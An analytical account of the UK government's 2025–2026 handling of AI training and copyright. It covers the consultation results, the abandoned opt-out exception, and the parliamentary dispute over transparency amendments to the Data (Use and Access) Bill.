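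On 25 February, the last day for responses, more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album organised by Newton-Rex and made up of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Newspapers carried the slogan "Make It Fair" on their front pages the same day. The Commons committees for culture and technology then urged the government to hold off introducing the exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the culture committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, objected to a system in which "all works are fair game unless creators say so" when the technology to enforce an opt-out did not exist.

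Two of Bryant's fellow Labour MPs gave him some credit for listening, without endorsing the opt-out. In December he had promised "endless meetings" with the creative industries, and Paul Waugh welcomed his commitment to make any change depend on a technical solution. On 14 May Frith, still a critic of the opt-out, thanked him for being "generous with his time today and in the process to date", as Parallel Parliament records.

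### The consultation results

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online form and 1,410 by email. Officials recorded each respondent's preferred option, and did so for emailed responses where possible.

| Option | Share of respondents preferring it |
|---|---|
| 0: no change | 10% |
| 1: licence required in all cases | 81% |
| 2: broad exception without an opt-out | "A very low number" |
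| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% |

Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Many responses repeated or built on templates that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one separately. According to one template, small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most vulnerable to competition from AI. Officials also warned that the AI users who responded might not represent all the sectors that use AI.

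The 81% therefore reflects good organisation as well as strong feeling. But templates do not explain why so few others defended the government's preferred option. The 3% who did included the IP Federation, which represents innovative companies and wanted ministers to act "without delay". Many supporters attached conditions, and several large AI developers wanted Option 2 instead. With so little support from either side, the compromise was difficult to defend in Parliament.

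### How ministers withdrew their preference

Bryant did not abandon the opt-out himself. When the Labour MP Alison Hume asked on 14 May 2025 whether it was still the government's preferred approach, he answered that ministers had always been consulting on a package that included a technical solution (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Eight days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was more direct, telling MPs he regretted that, by stating a preference, "it appeared to some that I had taken a side". When a Labour colleague asked him to confirm that the government had abandoned the opt-out, Kyle said he had believed it might bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". The exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). On 3 June Bryant quoted Kyle's words to the Commons as the government's position (Parallel Parliament,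 2025).

Kyle had acted before knowing whether anyone could build the tool. He announced expert working groups in the same speech, but the group on technical standards did not meet until 25 November, six months later. Political opposition had already considerably weakened Option 3 before ministers could apply Bryant's technical test.

Pinsent Masons reported that Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle in September 2025, still wanted a package that "delivers for both sides". In her statement of 18 March 2026, published as the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she said the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out and that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The March 2026 report, published the same day, also cited gaps in the evidence and the pace of change in AI. Neither document ruled out every exception, and Computer Weekly's *UK government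 puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* pointed out that ministers might still introduce one later.

The UK Government reported real progress on tools for opting out, but nothing close to what Bryant had described. Several popular platforms now let users block common AI crawlers by ticking a box. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare launched a service that blocks them by default on the websites it hosts. New standards let rights holders state a price or other licence terms, as well as refuse. In the EU, developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act commit to obeying robots.txt, and British rights holders may benefit if those companies do so everywhere.

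Officials concluded that current tools "do not support all right holders' needs", and that adoption and compliance remained difficult. Small rights holders often lacked the time or knowledge to use the tools, and small developers might struggle to keep up with the standards. At the November meeting, seven months into the "12 to 18 months" that Bryant had hoped for, some working group members preferred reservations attached to individual works, while others preferred controls on whole websites.

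The government decided to leave the development of tools mainly to the market and to work with both sectors on best practice, while keeping regulation under review. Kendall promised to review how creators can control their work online and to set up a working group on whether independent creators need help licensing their work.

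## Transparency and the dispute over the data bill

Transparency had the widest support of the three measures in Bryant's package. If the photographer with the lighthouse picture suspects that a company trained on it, she can sue only if she can show that the company copied it. The company has little reason to buy a licence if she will never find out. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, asked the Lords on 4 June 2025 how owners could "take people to court to get back our royalties" when they could not see the infringement, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025) records.

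Bryant supported transparency in principle. In an exchange published on John Whittingdale's website, he called it "a key element of our consultation" and said he wanted the creative industries to know when developers were using their works, so that they could refuse or be paid. Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, had asked him to promise legislation on transparency whatever the outcome of the consultation, but Bryant replied only that the government had presented a package.

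Some MPs argued that disclosure would also help British AI companies. Pete Wishart told the Commons on 14 May that American technology giants gained an unfair advantage by ignoring copyright law, and that disclosure would put UK start-ups "on a level playing field" with them (Parallel Parliament).

Bryant's reservations were about how disclosure would be designed. On 7 May he told MPs that a list of "millions and millions of URLs" (web addresses) visited by crawlers would be "neither effective nor proportionate", according to Parallel Parliament. His objection was reasonable because the photographer would have to guess that a crawler had found her picture on the hotel's page, and a visit does not prove that the developer kept the picture. On 3 June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), he added that somebody prominent in music had explained in detail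 what disclosure would have to cover in that industry, and had warned that publishing would need something completely different.

### What Baroness Kidron wanted from developers

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, had persuaded peers to add copyright clauses to the data bill before it reached the Commons in February 2025. Victoria Collins put them to MPs again in May, as new clauses 2 to 6. Ministers would have had six months after the bill became law to draft regulations imposing duties on companies that have links with the UK and run web crawlers or general-purpose AI models.

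| Subject | What a company would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Comply with UK copyright law wherever the copying or training took place |
| Crawlers | Name each crawler, its owner, its purposes and the companies receiving its data, and give copyright owners a contact for complaints |
| Training material | Disclose the web addresses visited, the text and data used and how it obtained them, with information that could identify individual works, and update this every month |
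| Enforcement | Answer to the Information Commissioner, who could demand information, carry out assessments and impose fines, and face claims for damages from copyright owners |

The duty to help identify individual works partly met Bryant's complaint about web addresses. It might have let the photographer find her picture even if she did not know that a crawler had collected the hotel's copy. But a developer with billions of untitled pictures might not know whose they were, and the clauses left ministers to decide what information would be enough.

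The duty to comply with UK copyright law went well beyond transparency. It would have applied that law to AI training in California and created the same risks as Option 1.

Creative groups and their allies wanted the duties immediately because the copying was continuing. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, told Bryant on 14 May that some developers were "feigning licensing negotiations" with rights holders whose works they were scraping. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Caroline Dinenage contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner quoted Kidron's objection that creators were having to "build AI for free with our work, and then rent it back".

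### The bill's passage, February to June 2025

When MPs first debated the bill in February, Wishart welcomed the Lords clauses as "a security and a guarantee for our creative sector" (Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025)). The government then removed the clauses in a Commons committee that began work on 4 March.

On 7 May Bryant offered two clauses. New clause 16 would give ministers 12 months to publish an assessment of the economic impact of all four consultation options. New clause 17 would give them the same time to report on technical tools for copyright owners, developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. Parallel Parliament records Ben Spencer's reply that the government had "in effect announced a plan to respond to their own consultation". New clause 20, from Spencer's party, would have required a plan for transparency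 by 16 September 2025.

The Commons adopted Bryant's clauses and sent the bill back to the Lords. A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text, and they passed this one back and forth for five weeks, a process known as ping-pong. Kidron's side asked for less as the exchanges continued.

| Lords amendment | What ministers would have had to do | Lords voted for it | Commons rejected it |
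|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | Make regulations on transparency, which could be lighter for small developers and those registered in the UK | 12 May | 14 May |
| 49D | Make regulations on transparency, linked to the report the government had promised | 19 May | 22 May |
| 49F | Publish a draft bill on copyright infringement and transparency, to a fixed timetable | 2 June, and again on 4 June | 3 June, and again on 10 June |

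Peers passed amendment 49D by 287 votes to 118, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The only reason the Commons gave for rejecting it was that it "would involve charges on public funds", according to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The Commons did not need to give another reason because it has the final say over public spending.

By 2 June, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue" between the Houses (Westminster Brief). The Lords defeated the government on the subject that day, for the fourth time by Dinenage's count, and a fifth defeat followed on 4 June. If each House had insisted on its position once more, the bill would have fallen. The minister in the Lords warned peers that they were close to doing something "unprecedented" (Westminster Brief). Kidron did not want to destroy the bill and promised to accept whatever the Commons decided next.

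On 10 June Bryant put the government's final concessions to MPs. The report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any new rules. Ministers would publish it and the economic assessment within nine months instead of 12, and would make a progress statement to Parliament within six months. The Lords gave way the next day. The bill passed without Kidron's transparency amendments (Hogan Lovells, *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*, 2025) and became law later that month. Its provisions on copyright and AI require ministers to publish documents but do not require developers to disclose anything.

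### Bryant's reasons and the replies

Bryant argued most often that Parliament should legislate "in the round" rather than piecemeal. Officials were still reading the consultation responses, and hardly anyone had publicly raised some of the questions, such as who owns the copyright in AI-generated material and whether performers should have legal rights over their own likeness. Wishart answered on 7 May that AI was "ingesting our whole creative catalogue as we speak", and that creators could not wait a year for reports or three years for legislation.

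Those questions matter, but a company can list its training data before Parliament settles who owns the pictures its model produces. Bryant also had no date for the wider law. When the Liberal Democrat MP Mike Martin asked for one on 3 June, Bryant answered "As soon as possible" and said he did not control the government's legislative timetable. Another MP predicted in the same debate that the ministers would be promoted before the new bill appeared (Westminster Brief). Bryant and Peter Kyle both left their posts that September.

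Bryant also said that disclosure rules would not make "the blindest bit of difference" unless somebody enforced them, and asked what would happen if companies refused to provide the information. Kidron's original clauses put the Information Commissioner in charge of enforcement, but Bryant rejected this because the commissioner's office had "neither the skills nor the resources". His worry was reasonable, since the office regulates personal data, but Parliament could have supplied both or chosen another regulator. When amendment 49F required the draft bill to cover enforcement, Bryant objected to that too, asking who would decide whether the bill's provisions were good enough.

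Anneliese Midgley, a Labour MP, asked Bryant whether he would let theft continue in retail or farming. He replied that enforcing the law was traditionally a matter for the courts, and on 10 June he reminded MPs that the 1988 copyright Act lets owners sue (Westminster Brief). But as Lord Berkeley pointed out, owners need evidence to sue.

This dispute reflected a disagreement about what a clear law achieves. Bryant complained on 7 May that people kept telling him copyright law was certain while demanding that he change it, and said "Those two things cannot be true at the same time". They can both be true, because a clear law may still need better enforcement, just as a clear speed limit may still need cameras. Dinenage made this point on 3 June, after Bryant had again described copyright law as robust, when she said "it is robust, but it is being ignored".

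Bryant was inconsistent about how much Kidron's amendments would change the law. In February he told Whittingdale that they "do change copyright law", and Whittingdale replied that they only clarified what he believed the law already was. In May Bryant dismissed the first of the revived clauses as an instruction to obey the law. His February description was more accurate, because that clause would have extended UK law to copying abroad.

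Bryant's objection to making law by regulation was better founded. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but cannot normally amend them, and Kidron's clauses would have let ministers put anything in regulations that an Act of Parliament could contain. Bryant told Wishart in February that ministers would "basically write the law in secondary legislation", and said he was surprised by Wishart's support because Wishart normally opposed such powers. Wishart said he was "not particularly averse" to regulations if they achieved the right result, and that his constituents wanted the clauses.

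Amendment 49F largely met this objection, since MPs and peers could have examined a draft bill in detail and amended the bill that followed. Bryant then argued that a draft would slow things down, because a full bill would still have to follow it. That might have been persuasive if a full bill had been coming, but more than a year later the government had still not decided whether to legislate.

Bryant also objected to 49F on constitutional grounds. He said that one session of Parliament could not bind a later one, just as no Parliament can bind its successor. He said he knew of no earlier bill that had required ministers to produce another bill and specified its contents. Dinenage accused him of "dancing on the head of a pin", arguing that all legislation binds those who come afterwards in some way.

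The amendment may well have been unusual, but it would have required ministers to publish a draft bill, and Parliament could still have rejected the draft or repealed the requirement. By then the government was itself offering to legally require ministers to publish reports. It was harder to answer Bryant's practical question about who would judge whether the draft bill did enough.

Polly Billington cited the bill that became the Digital Economy Act 2010 as a precedent. She said Lord Mandelson, then business secretary, had included a "Napster clause", named after an early service for sharing music files. It would have let the government act later if illegal downloading threatened to severely weaken the music industry. She asked why ministers, if they were now giving themselves a duty to report, should not also take a power to act on what they found. Wishart agreed that the 2010 Act showed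 this was possible.

After reading the 2010 debates during the following weekend, Bryant told MPs on 10 June that the earlier government had published a white paper (a formal statement of its plans) before legislating, that large parts of the bill had been dropped because of the general election, and that most of the Act had never taken effect. His account weakens the precedent as a model of success, but it does not show that Parliament was unable to create the reserve power Billington had proposed. Such a power would, however, have raised Bryant's objection to regulations again.

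Finally, Bryant maintained that the bill had never been about copyright. The Conservatives had introduced most of it before the 2024 election, and both main parties had promised to bring it back without mentioning copyright. By tradition, the Lords does not block measures that a governing party promised before winning an election. On 10 June, he warned that further delay would endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to the UK, which depended on the UK's data law being settled.

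This was a good reason for peers to give way eventually, but a weaker one for keeping copyright out of the bill. On 7 May the Commons had accepted Bryant's amendment adding "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems" to the bill's formal title, according to the voting records of TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks Parliament. The government had put copyright reports into the bill, so by then the dispute was over how much more it should contain. In the Lords, Lord Brennan compared the bill to a bus that ministers should board because the next one might be several years away.

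### Transparency policy after the Act

Bryant promised two working groups, one on transparency and the other on technical tools, that would each include creative businesses and AI companies. He also wanted a separate group of MPs and peers to act as an informal sounding board. He apologised to the House because officials had emailed the committee chairs about this group late on a Friday night, using an unmonitored address. Dinenage doubted that the groups would achieve much. She said the AI companies had walked away from the Conservatives' talks and the government was proposing "exactly the same working group".

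The government kept to its timetable. In the progress statement of 15 December 2025, published by Parallel Parliament, ministers reported that they had set up four expert groups, including one on information and transparency, and had met MPs in October and peers in November. In a written answer in January 2026, the minister Ian Murray called the culture department's working groups successful and said they included some independent creators.

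The March 2026 report did not propose a legal duty to disclose training data. Officials found that the creative industries wanted more transparency but disagreed about what developers should reveal and how disclosure should work. Ministers decided to examine best practice as part of the review Kendall had promised. The disagreement bears out Bryant's warning that disclosure would be hard to design, a problem that the draft bill in amendment 49F would have forced ministers to address.

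Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, published in April 2026, called for a law requiring developers to disclose copyright works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond. The business department replied on 27 August that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights", and that it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. It did not rule out a legal duty, but said that any requirement would have to be "workable and proportionate", much the same test Bryant had used in May 2025.

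By then it was unclear who would make the decision. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department in which Bryant had served. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The business department took AI growth and investment, and the culture department took oversight of the technology sector. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department. The business department had answered Phelan's petition, but the culture department's September staff chart (DCMS, 2026) includes a unit called "Creative Industries and AI".

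On 13 October 2026 Dinenage wrote to Murray, by then the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department were in charge of AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their work, including best practice on transparency. She noted that ministers had yet to say what regulatory action they planned to take while the technology continued to develop "at pace", and asked for answers by 30 October. No public reply had been found by early December.
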